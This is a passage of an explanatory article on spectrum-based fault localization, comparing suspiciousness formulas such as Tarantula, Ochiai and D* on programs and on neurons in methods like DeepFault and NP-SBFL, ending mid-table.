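# Ranking neurons by suspiciousness scores taken from program debugging

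## How debuggers rank program statements by passing and failing tests

Spectrum-based fault localization is a debugging technique that ranks the parts of a system by comparing how often they are used in passing and failing tests. Software engineers developed it in the early 2000s to find faulty lines in programs. A line that failing tests run often and passing tests run rarely gets a high suspiciousness score, and the programmer reads the highest-scoring lines first. Since 2019, starting with DeepFault, researchers have computed the same scores for neurons in trained neural networks, hoping to find those that cause wrong answers. The best evidence on how well the scores work comes from ordinary programs.

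### Four counts for every line

A test case pairs an input with the output the program should give for it. The test passes if the program gives that output and fails otherwise. A collection of tests is called a test suite. While the tests run, a tool can record coverage, meaning which statements each test ran.

*Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization* (Jones, Harrold and Stasko, 2002) explains its method on a 13-line program called `mid()`, which should print the middle one of three numbers x, y and z. One line has a bug that sets the answer m to y instead of x. Five of the six tests pass. The other, with the numbers 2, 1 and 3, fails because the program prints 1 instead of 2.

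Call a statement active in a test if the test runs it. For any one statement, every test then falls into one of four groups: active and passed (as, with s for success), active and failed (af), inactive and passed (ns), inactive and failed (nf). These four counts make up the statement's hit spectrum. Adding af and nf gives F, the number of failing tests, and adding as and ns gives S, the number of passing tests. Here F is 1 and S is 5. These are the counts for six of the thirteen lines, with three suspiciousness scores worked out from them:

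| Line of `mid()` | as | af | ns | nf | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if (y < z)` | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| `if (x < y)` | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| `m = y` (correct here) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `else if (x < z)` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| `m = y` (the bug) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| print m | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

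All three scores rank the buggy line first, even though one passing test also runs it. That test uses the inputs 3, 3 and 5, and because x and y are equal, copying the wrong one doesn't change the result. Some older methods took the lines that a failing test ran and removed every line that a passing test also ran. Jones and Harrold (2005) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* that this leaves no lines in `mid()`. A graded score avoids the problem because it allows passing tests to run the faulty line occasionally.

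### Where the formulas come from

Tarantula started as a way of colouring source code. Jones and colleagues first tried three flat colours: red for lines that only failing tests ran, green for lines that only passing tests ran, yellow for the rest. Most of the lines that mattered came out yellow, which helped nobody. So they let the colour slide from green to red according to the share of failing tests and the share of passing tests that ran the line. Written as a score that rises with suspicion, this is

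Tarantula = (af/F) / (af/F + as/S).

Using shares instead of raw counts matters because most suites have many more passing tests than failing ones. Suppose all 10 failing tests and 20 of 200 passing tests run a line. Raw counts of 10 against 20 would colour it yellowish green, while shares of 100% against 10% would colour it reddish orange.

The Ochiai score is older than any of these tools. It takes its name from a study of fish, *Zoogeographical studies on the soleoid fishes found in Japan* (1957), which dealt with the soles of different Japanese waters. The measure suits that kind of comparison: divide the number of species that two regions share by the square root of the product of their two totals. Debugging got the coefficient by way of molecular biology, when Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2006), in *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization*, tried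 it on programs. In place of two regions there are now two sets of tests, the F tests that fail and the af + as tests that run the statement. They have af tests in common, so

Ochiai = af / sqrt(F × (af + as)).

The Ochiai coefficient gives a statement a score of 1 if it runs in every failing test and in no passing test. On the Siemens suite, a standard set of small C programs with planted bugs, Abreu and colleagues found that Ochiai reduced the amount of code to inspect by 5% on average compared with the next best coefficient, and by up to 30% in specific cases.

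D*, also written DStar, is the newest of the three. Wong, Debroy and colleagues proposed it in *The DStar Method for Effective Software Fault Localization* (2014). Its formula is af raised to a chosen power, divided by (as + nf). The score falls with the number of passing tests that ran the statement (as) and the number of failing tests that did not run it (nf). The power gives extra weight to the failing tests that ran the statement (af). Debuggers have mostly used a power of 2, and DeepFault uses 3.

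The three formulas give the same order in `mid()`, as they always do with a single failing test, but their rankings can differ when several tests fail. Suppose a suite has 10 failing and 100 passing tests. One line runs in a single failing test and no passing tests, and another runs in all 10 failing tests and 10 passing ones. Tarantula gives the first line 1.00 and the second 0.91. Ochiai gives them 0.32 and 0.71, and D* with a power of 2 gives 0.11 and 10, so both rank the second line higher. The original Tarantula display addressed this by drawing a line very dark if few tests of either kind ran it, so the first line would have been pure red but barely visible. When Jones and Harrold turned the display into a ranking, they left out this darkening and used only the colour.

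Jones and Harrold tested the ranking on 122 faulty versions of the Siemens programs. In 55.7% of them, a programmer working down the list would have reached the fault after reading less than a tenth of the executable code.

### Why counting runs makes sense for code

A statement that did not run during a test cannot have produced that test's wrong output. In `mid()`, the failing test runs seven of the thirteen lines, so a debugger can rule out the other six before anyone picks a formula. A program's fault also usually lies in one or a few lines that a programmer can change. Once somebody has fixed the bug, a researcher can see from the fix which lines were at fault and check how high the ranking had put them.

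Each of these has exceptions in real programs. About 30% of real bug fixes only add code, according to *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017). In these cases every existing statement is correct and the fault is a missing one, so Pearson and colleagues had to mark by hand every place where the missing code could go. Another 3% of faults lie wholly in declarations, which never run. Coverage can also fail to separate faulty statements from correct ones. When Jones and colleagues coloured 20 faulty versions of a larger program called Space, two versions showed almost no red. Both had their fault in start-up code that all or most tests ran.

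Most of the formulas measure the statistical association between running a statement and failing a test, as Henderson (2018) notes in *How to Evaluate Statistical Fault Localization*. The simplest, the Barinel score, is 1 − as/(af + as), which is the share of a statement's runs that ended in failure. This association can mislead. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *DeepFL* that failing tests may run code that had no part in the failure, and that tests may run faulty code and still pass by luck. Both happen in `mid()`. The test with 3, 3 and 5 runs the faulty line but passes by luck. The line `else if (x < z)` is correct but scores 0.71 because the program has to go through it to reach the bug.

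To get more than a correlation, a debugger can change a statement and run the tests again. Mutation-based fault localization automates this. It makes many small edits, called mutants, to each statement and gives a high score to statements where an edit changes the outcome of failing tests. This takes a lot of computing time because the whole suite has to run again for each edit. Pearson and colleagues used over 100,000 processor-hours on it.

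### What happened when the bugs were real

For about a decade, papers compared the formulas mostly on bugs that students, researchers or mutation tools had deliberately put into programs. These comparisons led to a rough consensus that Ochiai beats Tarantula and D* beats both. Pearson and colleagues tested ten such claims separately on 2,995 artificial faults and on 310 real faults from open-source Java programs. They made the artificial faults by mutating the statements that the real fixes had changed, so both kinds were in the same places and were tested with the same test suites.

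A method's score is the rank it gives the faulty statement divided by the number of statements, so 0.04 means reading 4% of the list. For faults that span several statements, the main comparison uses the rank of the first one found. Metallaxis and MUSE are mutation-based methods, and Op2 is another formula that uses the test counts. The mean scores are below.

| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
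|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 0.0753 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
| D* | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 0.0405 |
| Barinel | 0.0562 | 0.0416 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 0.0429 |
| MUSE | 0.0781 | 0.2061 |

On the artificial faults, seven of the ten earlier claims held up, though the differences were small. On the real faults, none held up; four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. In a typical comparison, D* did better than Ochiai on 26 real faults, worse on 11, and exactly the same on 273. The smaller number of real faults doesn't explain this, because the differences on the artificial faults stayed significant after Pearson and colleagues averaged those faults down to 310 data points.

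The mutation-based methods fell furthest because they search by making the same kind of edits that plant the bugs. If a tool plants a bug by turning `a+b` into `a-b`, it can cancel the bug by turning it back. This makes planted bugs easy for these methods to find, but a single edit could reverse almost none of the real bugs in the study. Testing on planted bugs can therefore badly overrate such methods. Results on planted bugs also did not predict which formula was best for real ones.

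The spectrum formulas do work. In a randomly shuffled list, a single faulty statement sits halfway down on average, for a score of about 0.5. With four faulty statements, the first would appear at around 0.2. Every formula over the four counts does clearly better than this on both kinds of fault. The choice of formula matters little by comparison. In a wider analysis of 395 real faults, Pearson and colleagues found that it explained at most 2% of the variation in scores, after accounting for how hard each fault was to find.

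D* does better than a randomly ordered list, but it is still some way from being useful. It put a faulty statement in its top five for 30% of the real faults and in its top ten for 39%. In a survey cited by Pearson and colleagues, 98% of practitioners wanted the fault in the top ten. These figures also rest on the assumption that a programmer recognises the bug on reaching the right line, which Henderson calls obviously false but useful for comparing methods.

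Results had barely changed by 2025, when *A Study on Different Spectra in Fault Localization* (Hamparsomian and Chaim, 2025) tested Ochiai and Tarantula on 319 real faults. Using statement coverage, Ochiai ranked the fault first in 3% of cases, in the top five in 30% and in the top ten in 41%. Tarantula's figures were 3%, 29% and 41%. Recording how values flow between statements, instead of which statements ran, made little difference to either formula. A neural network trained on the same statement coverage did worse, with 26% in the top ten. The study is only partly independent confirmation of the earlier results, because it drew on the same collection of bugs as Pearson and colleagues and reused their statement coverage data.

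### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of an image into a score for each kind of object the image might show. It does this in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Each neuron in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in the networks relevant here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0. The inputs 3 and 4 give a sum of 2, so it outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give −2, so it outputs 0, which is roughly the equivalent of a line of code that did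 not run. Leaky ReLU keeps a small fraction of a negative sum, often a hundredth, so the same neuron would output −0.02 for the inputs 1 and 4.

Training sets a network's weights using many examples with known answers. The trained network then assigns each image to the class with the highest score. If that class is wrong, the misclassification counts as a failing test in debugging.

Training relies on the gradient, a list of slopes. The gradient of a quantity, such as the size of the network's error, gives how fast that quantity would rise with a small increase in each number it depends on. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input. With the weights fixed, the gradient of one neuron's output with respect to the pixels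 shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make that neuron more active. Taking repeated small steps in that direction is called gradient ascent.

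## How the scores were carried over to neurons

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) were, as far as they knew, the first to compute these scores for neurons, in *DeepFault*. Their method replaces program statements with hidden neurons, and tests with images that the network has to classify. Running a statement has no obvious counterpart, because a network computes every neuron for every image. DeepFault therefore sets an activation threshold and counts a neuron as active for an image only if its output is above that threshold.

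### From a test set to a list of suspects

DeepFault starts from a network that has finished training, and it leaves the weights alone. It also needs a test set with known answers. The ranking then takes six steps:

1. Run the network on every image in the test set and record the output of every hidden neuron.
2. For each image, mark each neuron as active or inactive by comparing its output with the threshold.
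3. Mark each image as correct or failed, depending on the class the network gave it.
4. For each neuron, fill in the hit spectrum (as, af, ns and nf), with correct images in place of passing tests.
5. Compute a suspiciousness score from the four counts.
6. Sort the neurons by score and take the k highest.

Each neuron's four counts add up to the number of images. F and S are the same for every neuron because they depend only on the network's answers. Neurons can differ independently only in af and as, which determine the other two counts.

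MNIST_1, one of the networks in the study, has five hidden layers of 30 neurons, which gives 150 neurons to rank. It classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and gets 96.6% of the test images right. A run over the whole test set therefore has about 340 failing images and 9,660 passing ones. The study's other image collection, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, birds and cars. The three networks that Eniser and colleagues trained on it were between 70.1% and 76.1% accurate, so they failed on 2,390 to 2,990 of the 10,000 test images.

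A neuron counts as active when its output exceeds a threshold that the user chooses in advance. Rashedi and Schupp set the threshold to 0 for their tests in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2025) because this already gave a reasonable spread of scores. They expect a higher threshold to help where most neurons are active for most images. With a threshold of 0, a neuron is active whenever its weighted inputs and bias add up to a positive number, so outputs of 0.001 and 50 count the same. This also holds for leaky ReLU, which all of DeepFault's networks use, because a negative sum gives a slightly negative output.

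Rashedi and Schupp count for a whole layer at once. They write the layer's activity for each image as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per neuron, and add the row to the layer's running counts for correct or failed images. On 1,280 images and a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, this took 0.25 seconds, against 27.09 seconds for DeepFault's public code. Part of the gap is because they count for a single layer, while DeepFault counts for all of them.

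### Three formulas and three neurons

DeepFault uses the debugging formulas unchanged. For neurons they read as follows:

- Tarantula = (af/F) / (af/F + as/S). Here af/F is the share of failed images for which the neuron was active, and as/S is the same share for correct images.
- Ochiai = af / sqrt(F × (af + as)), where af + as is the number of images for which the neuron was active.
- D* = af³ / (as + nf). The bottom line counts the images where activity and failure disagree.

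Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong and 900 right. Neuron A is active for most of the images the network gets wrong and a tenth of those it gets right. Neuron B is rarely active, but when it is, the network is usually wrong. Neuron C is active for every image.

| Neuron | as | af | ns | nf | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 810 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 4,655 |
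| B | 5 | 10 | 895 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 10.5 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1,111 |

Neuron A was active for 80 of the 100 failures and 90 of the 900 correct images. These are shares of 0.8 and 0.1, so its Tarantula score is 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89. It was active 170 times in all, so its Ochiai score is 80 / sqrt(100 × 170) = 0.61. Its D* score is 80³ / (90 + 20), or about 4,655. D* scores have no upper limit and grow with the size of the test set, but this doesn't matter for the ranking, which uses only their order.

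Tarantula ranks B first. B was active for 10% of the failures and about 0.6% of the correct images, a ratio of 18 to 1, while the ratio for A is 8 to 1. Tarantula depends only on this ratio, so it makes no difference that B was inactive for 90 of the 100 failures. Ochiai and D* rank A first because their scores also depend on the number of failures for which a neuron was inactive.

They also put C above B, which is harder to defend. C is active whatever the image and answer, so a researcher can't learn from its activity whether the network failed. It scores fairly well because it was active in all 100 failures, and its activity on 900 correct images doesn't lower the score enough to cancel this out. The order stays the same if the power in D* is lowered from 3 to the more usual 2, which gives 58 for A, 1.1 for B and 11 for C. If a researcher takes the top two neurons as suspects, Tarantula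 gives B and A, and the other two formulas give A and C.

### Which neurons and which images to count

DeepFault ranks only the hidden neurons. The neurons of the input layer just hold the pixels, so Eniser and colleagues treat them as correct by construction. They leave out the output layer because its neurons only combine weighted values from the layer before, which they think gives those neurons little influence on the decision. This reason is less convincing, since every hidden neuron also combines weighted values, and training sets the output layer's weights along with all the others. A better reason might be that the output neurons' values are the network's answer. Among images of the digit 9, the output neuron for 4 can have the highest value only when the network is wrong, so it would look very suspicious, but this would not explain the failure.

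In their experiments, Eniser and colleagues also run the analysis separately for each class, because images of the same class produce similar patterns of activity. A network that recognises ten digits therefore gets ten rankings. Mixing the classes can give misleading scores. Suppose a network gets 60 of 1,000 images of 9 wrong, and 280 of the 9,000 images of other digits. A neuron that is active for every 9 and no other digit has a Tarantula score of 0.64 over the whole test set, only because 9s are harder than the other digits. Among the 9s alone, the neuron is active for every image, right or wrong, so its score drops to 0.50.

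Splitting the test set by digit leaves fewer failures to count. MNIST_1 has about 34 failures per digit on average, so a few odd images can change a neuron's score. Rashedi and Schupp describe a 2021 variant by Duran and colleagues that divides the failures further into pairs of classes, such as 4s that the network takes for 9s. Each digit has nine possible wrong answers, so 34 failures average fewer than four per pair.

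Rashedi and Schupp count per class for a different purpose, which is to find neurons that push the network towards one chosen class. They count only over images that belong to that class. As printed, this seems to be the reverse of what their purpose requires. If the chosen class is 0, a failure is a 0 that the network took for another digit, so the high-scoring neurons are those that were active when the network missed a 0. The counts leave out images of other digits, so they can't show which neurons were active when the network took one of those for a 0.

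DeepFault sorts the neurons by score and keeps the k most suspicious. A programmer checking a ranked list of statements can stop after finding the bug, but Eniser and colleagues argue that looking for one defective neuron has limited value because a network's output combines the effects of many neurons. They tried k = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on the MNIST networks and k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on the larger CIFAR-10 networks. Ten neurons are about 7% of the hidden neurons in MNIST_1. The method has no rule for choosing k, and none of the scoring formulas has a natural cut-off between sound and defective neurons.

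When neurons have equal scores, DeepFault ranks those closer to the output first, on the grounds that deeper layers learn more meaningful representations of the input. Tarantula easily produces ties, since every neuron active for at least one failed image and no correct ones scores exactly 1, and every neuron active for all images scores exactly 0.5. The tie rule can therefore determine which neurons enter the top k, and its preference for deeper layers is not based on the counts.

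This makes it hard to conclude much from where the most suspicious neurons were. In MNIST_3, a network with eight hidden layers of 20 neurons each, most of the top ten were in the last five layers whichever formula Eniser and colleagues used, but an even spread would put 62.5% of them there. In CIFAR_3, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the location depended on the formula. Most of the neurons picked using D* were in the early layers, unlike those picked using Tarantula.

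### What a high score is supposed to mean

The scores measure how closely a neuron's activity matches the network's failures. Both can be written as rows of ones and zeros, with one entry per image. The neuron's row has a 1 for each image on which the neuron was active, and the network's row has a 1 for each image on which its answer was wrong. Ochiai is the cosine of the angle between the two rows, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no 1 in common. Tarantula and D* compare the same rows with different formulas.

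Eniser and colleagues treat a high score as both a close match and a sign that the neuron is more likely to have contributed to the wrong answers. They attribute that contribution to poor weights left by training, describing the top k neurons as "undertrained" and their weights as needing further calibration. If this is right, an engineer can use the ranking to find which part of the network to fix.

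The counts alone can't establish this, because they contain no information about a neuron's weights, how training adjusted them, or what later layers do with the neuron's output. A neuron might correctly detect smudged strokes in a network that often misreads smudged digits. Its activity would closely match the failures even if the problem lay in how later layers use that information. The correct line `else if (x < z)` in `mid()` got its high score in a similar way.

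Eniser and colleagues base the stronger claim on an experiment in which they altered images to make the top k neurons more active. For most of the formulas and networks, this made more of the network's answers wrong than doing the same with randomly chosen neurons. They did not retrain the weights of the top k neurons to see whether the original failures went away, and left repair to future work.

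### Counting only neurons that contributed to the answer

An active neuron can have almost no effect on the answer, for instance because its outgoing weights are close to zero. DeepFault counts it like any other active neuron. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee try to keep such neurons out of the ranking. Their method, NP-SBFL, which they revised in 2025, first identifies the neurons that contributed to the answer for each image.

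It does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output score among the neurons, working backwards one layer at a time. A neuron's share is its relevance. For example, if the score for the class the network chose is 10, and three neurons in the last hidden layer contributed 6, 3 and 1 to it, their relevances are 6, 3 and 1. Each contribution is the neuron's output times the connecting weight, assuming for simplicity that there are no biases.

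Each of them then passes its relevance back to the layer before in the same way. Say that layer has two neurons, p and q:

- They supplied two thirds and one third of the input to the neuron with relevance 6, so p gets 4 and q gets 2.
- They supplied a quarter and three quarters of the input to the neuron with relevance 3, so p gets 0.75 and q gets 2.25.
- Only q fed the neuron with relevance 1, so q gets all of it.

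This gives p a relevance of 4.75 and q a relevance of 5.25, which again add up to 10. The total stays the same all the way back to the pixels. In general, if z_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, the relevance of neuron j is

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) × R_k,

where the inner sum runs over all the neurons i that feed into k.

NP-SBFL then picks out the critical neurons in each layer, which are the smallest set whose relevances add up to more than a chosen fraction of the total. Hashemifar and colleagues set this fraction at 0.7, so in the example the sum has to exceed 7. The neuron with relevance 6 isn't enough by itself, but adding the one with relevance 3 brings the sum to 9, so these two are critical and the third is not. A neuron that lowered the score has negative relevance and is never critical. For a failed image, NP-SBFL shares out the score for the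 wrong class, so the critical neurons are the ones that contributed most to the mistake.

The remaining steps resemble DeepFault's, but use Barinel in place of D*. Barinel is the share of a neuron's active cases that fail. In the earlier example, it would be 0.47 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.10 for C. The networks have the same layer sizes as DeepFault's but use ordinary ReLU, and a neuron is active if its output is above 0.

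In one printed version of the procedure, the filter lets an image add to a neuron's counts only if the neuron was critical for that image. The four counts then no longer add up to the size of the test set, and each neuron has its own F and S. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs 0 and contributes nothing, so it has no relevance and can't be critical. This should leave ns and nf at 0 for every neuron, in which case Tarantula gives 0.5 to any neuron that was critical for both a correct and a failed image. The published results only partly fit this reading. With ns and nf at 0, Ochiai becomes the square root of Barinel, so the two should pick the same neurons. On images altered to activate the suspects, the network's accuracy is nearly identical for the two formulas, but the reported share of those images that did activate the suspects can differ widely. For one CIFAR-10 network, it was 84% with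 Ochiai and 1% with Barinel.

Hashemifar and colleagues also object that DeepFault treats neurons one by one, even though a fault in one layer affects later layers. They therefore look for suspicious pathways, which are sequences of neurons that run through the network. Checking every pathway is impractical because choosing one neuron from each hidden layer gives about 24 million combinations in MNIST_1 and 25.6 billion in MNIST_3.

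NP-SBFL ranks each layer separately, takes the top k neurons in each, and joins them into pathways from the first layer to the last. Neurons share a pathway because they rank highly in their own layers. The joining step does not check whether one neuron strongly affects the next, or whether they tend to be active for the same images.

Ranking by layer also changes the meaning of k. In MNIST_3 with k = 10, DeepFault marks 10 of the 160 hidden neurons as suspicious. NP-SBFL marks 10 in each of eight layers, for a total of 80, which is half of the hidden neurons.

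## What the algebra of the scores implies for neurons

Because F and S are the same for every neuron in a ranking, the order depends only on how many failures (af) and how many correct images (as) each neuron was active for. Much about the rankings therefore follows from the algebra alone, including some results that a researcher might otherwise mistake for findings about networks.

### Tarantula and Barinel give the same order

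Dividing the top and bottom of the Tarantula formula by af/F gives

Tarantula = 1 / (1 + (F/S) × (as/af)).

F/S is the same for every neuron, so only as/af can change the order. Barinel, the share of a neuron's active cases that failed, comes out as

Barinel = 1 / (1 + as/af).

The Tarantula and Barinel scores both go down when as/af goes up, so they give the same ranking of neurons and the same top k. They differ only in scale. For example, if a neuron is active for the same fraction of failures as of correct images, its Tarantula score is 0.5 and its Barinel score is the network's error rate.

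*A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis* (Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao, 2011) proved that Tarantula ranks statements by af/as, and that CBI Increase, a formula from another debugging system, does too. The researchers' program had given slightly different results for the two formulas, and when they checked the code, they found a bug. The study of real Java faults by Pearson and colleagues also reports slightly different figures for Barinel and Tarantula (0.0416 and 0.0429). The formulas can't explain this difference, but rounding or the handling of ties might.

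Hashemifar and colleagues ran DeepFault with Tarantula and Barinel on six networks, using three values of k for each network. The 18 accuracies they report for Barinel are identical to the 18 for Tarantula. They take Barinel's agreement with the other formulas as a sign that different formulas find similar critical regions in a network. For DeepFault, Barinel's agreement with Tarantula is not evidence of this, because the two formulas would agree on any network, even an untrained one.

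For their own method, NP-SBFL, Barinel's accuracies are close to Ochiai's instead. Of the 36 accuracies reported for each formula, 31 are the same for Barinel and Ochiai, and the other five differ by at most about two percentage points. Tarantula's results are different. In one test on MNIST_1 with k = 1, the accuracy was 25.07% with Tarantula and 34.39% with each of the other two. Tarantula and Barinel should give the same results if F and S are the same for every neuron.

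A possible cause is the printed counting procedure. When the network gets an image wrong, the procedure adds one to the same counter whether or not the neuron was active. Read literally, this leaves nf at 0 for every neuron, so each neuron's F equals its own af. Ochiai is then the square root of Barinel, so both rank the neurons in the same order, while Tarantula becomes 1 / (1 + as/(as + ns)), which gives a different order. The procedure also counts a neuron as active if its output equals the threshold. With ReLU and a threshold of 0, every neuron would be active for every image, and nf would again be 0.

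Neither explanation is certain. The single counter may be a misprint, and elsewhere Hashemifar and colleagues write that a neuron's output must exceed 0. Also, if the two formulas picked the same neurons, five of the accuracies should not differ, and there should not be a wide gap in how often altered images activated the suspects. Explaining the pattern would require checking the counts in the published code.

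### How much each failure counts

As in the earlier examples, Tarantula can rank a neuron that is active for a single failure above one that is active for nearly all of them. Its ranking depends only on af/as, so doubling both the failures and the correct images for which a neuron is active leaves its rank unchanged. Ochiai ranks neurons in the same order as af²/(af + as), so a neuron that is active for twice as many failures keeps the same rank if it is active for four times as many cases in total.

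A neuron that is active for every image has an Ochiai score equal to the square root of the network's error rate. A neuron that is active only for failures scores sqrt(af/F), where af/F is the fraction of failures for which it is active, so it ranks above an always-active neuron only if that fraction is larger than the error rate. In a network that is wrong on 30% of images, a neuron that is active for a quarter of the failures and no correctly classified images ranks below one that is always active.

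Ochiai scores from different networks aren't comparable, because an always-active neuron's score depends on the network's error rate. Hashemifar and colleagues' version of MNIST_1 got 9,631 of 10,000 test images right, and CIFAR_1 got 7,066 right. An always-active neuron would score 0.19 in MNIST_1 and 0.54 in CIFAR_1, so a score of 0.4 is well above an always-active neuron's score in MNIST_1 but below it in CIFAR_1.

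### When D* ranks an always-active neuron first

D* has the same problem at much lower error rates. The table compares an always-active neuron with a hypothetical selective neuron that is active for 60% of the failures and 15% of the correct images. It does this for two networks tested on 1,000 images each, one with 300 failures and one with 40. The D* scores use an exponent of 3, as in DeepFault.

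| Network | Neuron | af | as | nf | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 300, S = 700 | Selective | 180 | 105 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 25,920 |
| F = 300, S = 700 | Always active | 300 | 700 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 38,571 |
| F = 40, S = 960 | Selective | 24 | 144 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86.4 |
| F = 40, S = 960 | Always active | 40 | 960 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 66.7 |

Tarantula and Ochiai rank the selective neuron first in both networks, but D* does so only in the more accurate one. The always-active neuron covers 1.67 times as many failures as the selective neuron, and D* cubes this count, so the always-active neuron's numerator is 4.6 times as large in both networks. In the more accurate network, its denominator, *as* + *nf*, is 6 times as large (960 against 160), which outweighs that advantage. In the less accurate network, its denominator is only 3.1 times as large (700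 against 225), so it scores higher than the selective neuron.

With these activation rates, the order changes at an error rate of about 14%. Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on MNIST networks with error rates of 3.4% to 5% and on CIFAR-10 networks with error rates of 23.9% to 29.9%, so the two groups are on opposite sides of that point. They ranked neurons separately for each class, so the error rate within each class is the one that matters, but the difference between the two groups is large.

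This may be one reason why the neurons that D* picked on CIFAR-10 did no better than random ones in the experiments. The explanation rests only on the formula, and nobody has shown that this is what happened. It requires the CIFAR-10 networks to have a fair number of neurons that are active for nearly every image, whether the network classifies it correctly or not. Even a neuron that is active for only 90% of the correctly classified images and 90% of the misclassified ones would score 29,823 in the less accurate network, more than the selective neuron.

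Rerunning DeepFault with the more usual power of 2 would be a simple test. In the less accurate network, the selective neuron then scores 144 and the always-active one scores 129, and their order reverses only at an error rate of about 34%. The order reverses at about 47% with Ochiai and never with Tarantula, because the selective neuron's Tarantula score is 0.80 at every error rate.

### The best formula for a single bug

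Debugging researchers have also tried to prove which formula is best. Naish and colleagues did this for a very small program with two if-then-else statements. The second statement should always set a variable to True, but one of its branches has a bug that sometimes sets it to False. The first statement is unrelated to the bug, though one of its branches may by chance run mostly in failing tests.

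They compared more than thirty formulas on this program. For up to 50 tests, they checked every possible combination of outcomes with at least one failure, and for more tests they sampled combinations at random. The table gives the share of combinations of 100 tests in which each formula ranked the buggy line first, with ties counting as a fraction. The last column covers only combinations where the buggy line ran in more than 90 of the 100 tests.

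| Formula | Gives the same order as | Bug ranked first | Bug ranked first when it ran in over 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | af / as | 82.2% | 18.7% |
| D* with a power of 1 | af / (as + F) | 88.6% | 56.0% |
| Ochiai | af² / (af + as) | 91.3% | 65.0% |
| Op | af − as/(S + 1) | 96.8% | 94.4% |

Naish and colleagues designed Op for this purpose and proved that no other formula does better on the small program for any number of tests. If a program has a single bug, every failing test must have run it, so a line with an nf above 0 cannot be the bug. The lines that ran in every failing test all have the same af, and the best guess among them is the one that ran in the fewest passing tests. Op produces this order because as/(S + 1) is always less than 1, so it only affects the order of lines with the same af.

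The proof covers only the small program, although Naish and colleagues say the argument can be extended to many other programs with a single bug. On real Java faults, Pearson and colleagues found that Op, which they call Op2, had a worse mean score than D*, Ochiai and Tarantula.

Naish and colleagues allow for several bugs in a program as long as one of them ran in every failing test. For neurons, this would require one faulty neuron to be active for every image the network got wrong, and there is little reason to expect that. In MNIST_1 the neuron would have to be active for about 340 misread images of ten different digits, and such a neuron is probably active for most of the other images too. Eniser and colleagues don't assume a single faulty neuron, since they think many neurons contribute to each answer.

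The condition would usually fail even if a researcher deliberately damaged a single neuron, because the network would still get some images wrong for the same reasons as before, and the damaged neuron might be inactive on those images.

The three neurons from the earlier example show what happens to Op when the condition fails. A was active for 80 of 100 failures and 90 of 900 correct images, B for 10 failures and 5 correct images, and C for every image. Op gives A about 79.9, B about 10 and C about 99, so the best formula for a single bug ranks the always-active neuron first.

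D* gets closer to Op as its power increases. With a very high power, it ranks neurons almost entirely by `af` and uses `as` only to break ties, so its order becomes the same as Op's. D* still ranks A above C with a power of 9, but C moves ahead with a power of 10. Raising the power makes sense when looking for one bug behind every failure, but it has the side effect of putting always-active neurons at the top in less accurate networks.

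Ranking neurons separately for each class might bring them closer to the single-bug condition. Naish and colleagues mention earlier work that splits failing tests into groups so that a single bug can account for each group. The misread 9s are more likely to share a cause than the failures on all ten digits, though nobody has shown that a single neuron causes them.

Tarantula has the opposite weakness. It found the bug only 18.7% of the time when the buggy line ran in almost every test. Similarly, a neuron with badly trained weights that is active for nearly every image would have a Tarantula score near 0.5 and would be unlikely to reach the top k. Such a neuron may still be harmful, but the counts contain almost no information about it, and the formulas deal with this in different ways.

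Later theoretical work compared about sixty formulas, again assuming a single bug. For nine of them, it found no better formula, and theorists have since proved that no formula can be at least as good as all the others in every case. Naish and colleagues had already made a weaker point about their small program. For any given set of tests, some formula ranks the bug first, but no single formula does so for every set. These results give no reason to choose one of DeepFault's three formulas over the others for neurons, because they depend on a condition that neurons probably don't meet.

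### Moving the threshold

So far af and as have been fixed, but for neurons they depend on the activation threshold. Moving it can reverse a ranking whichever formula is used. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, have these outputs for 100 failures and 900 correct images:

- P is at or below 0 for 20 failures, between 0 and 1 for 10, and above 1 for 70. For the correct images, the numbers are 180, 630 and 90.
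- Q is at or below 0 for 40 failures, between 0 and 1 for 50, and above 1 for 10. For the correct images, the numbers are 720, 90 and 90.

| Threshold | Neuron | af | as | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
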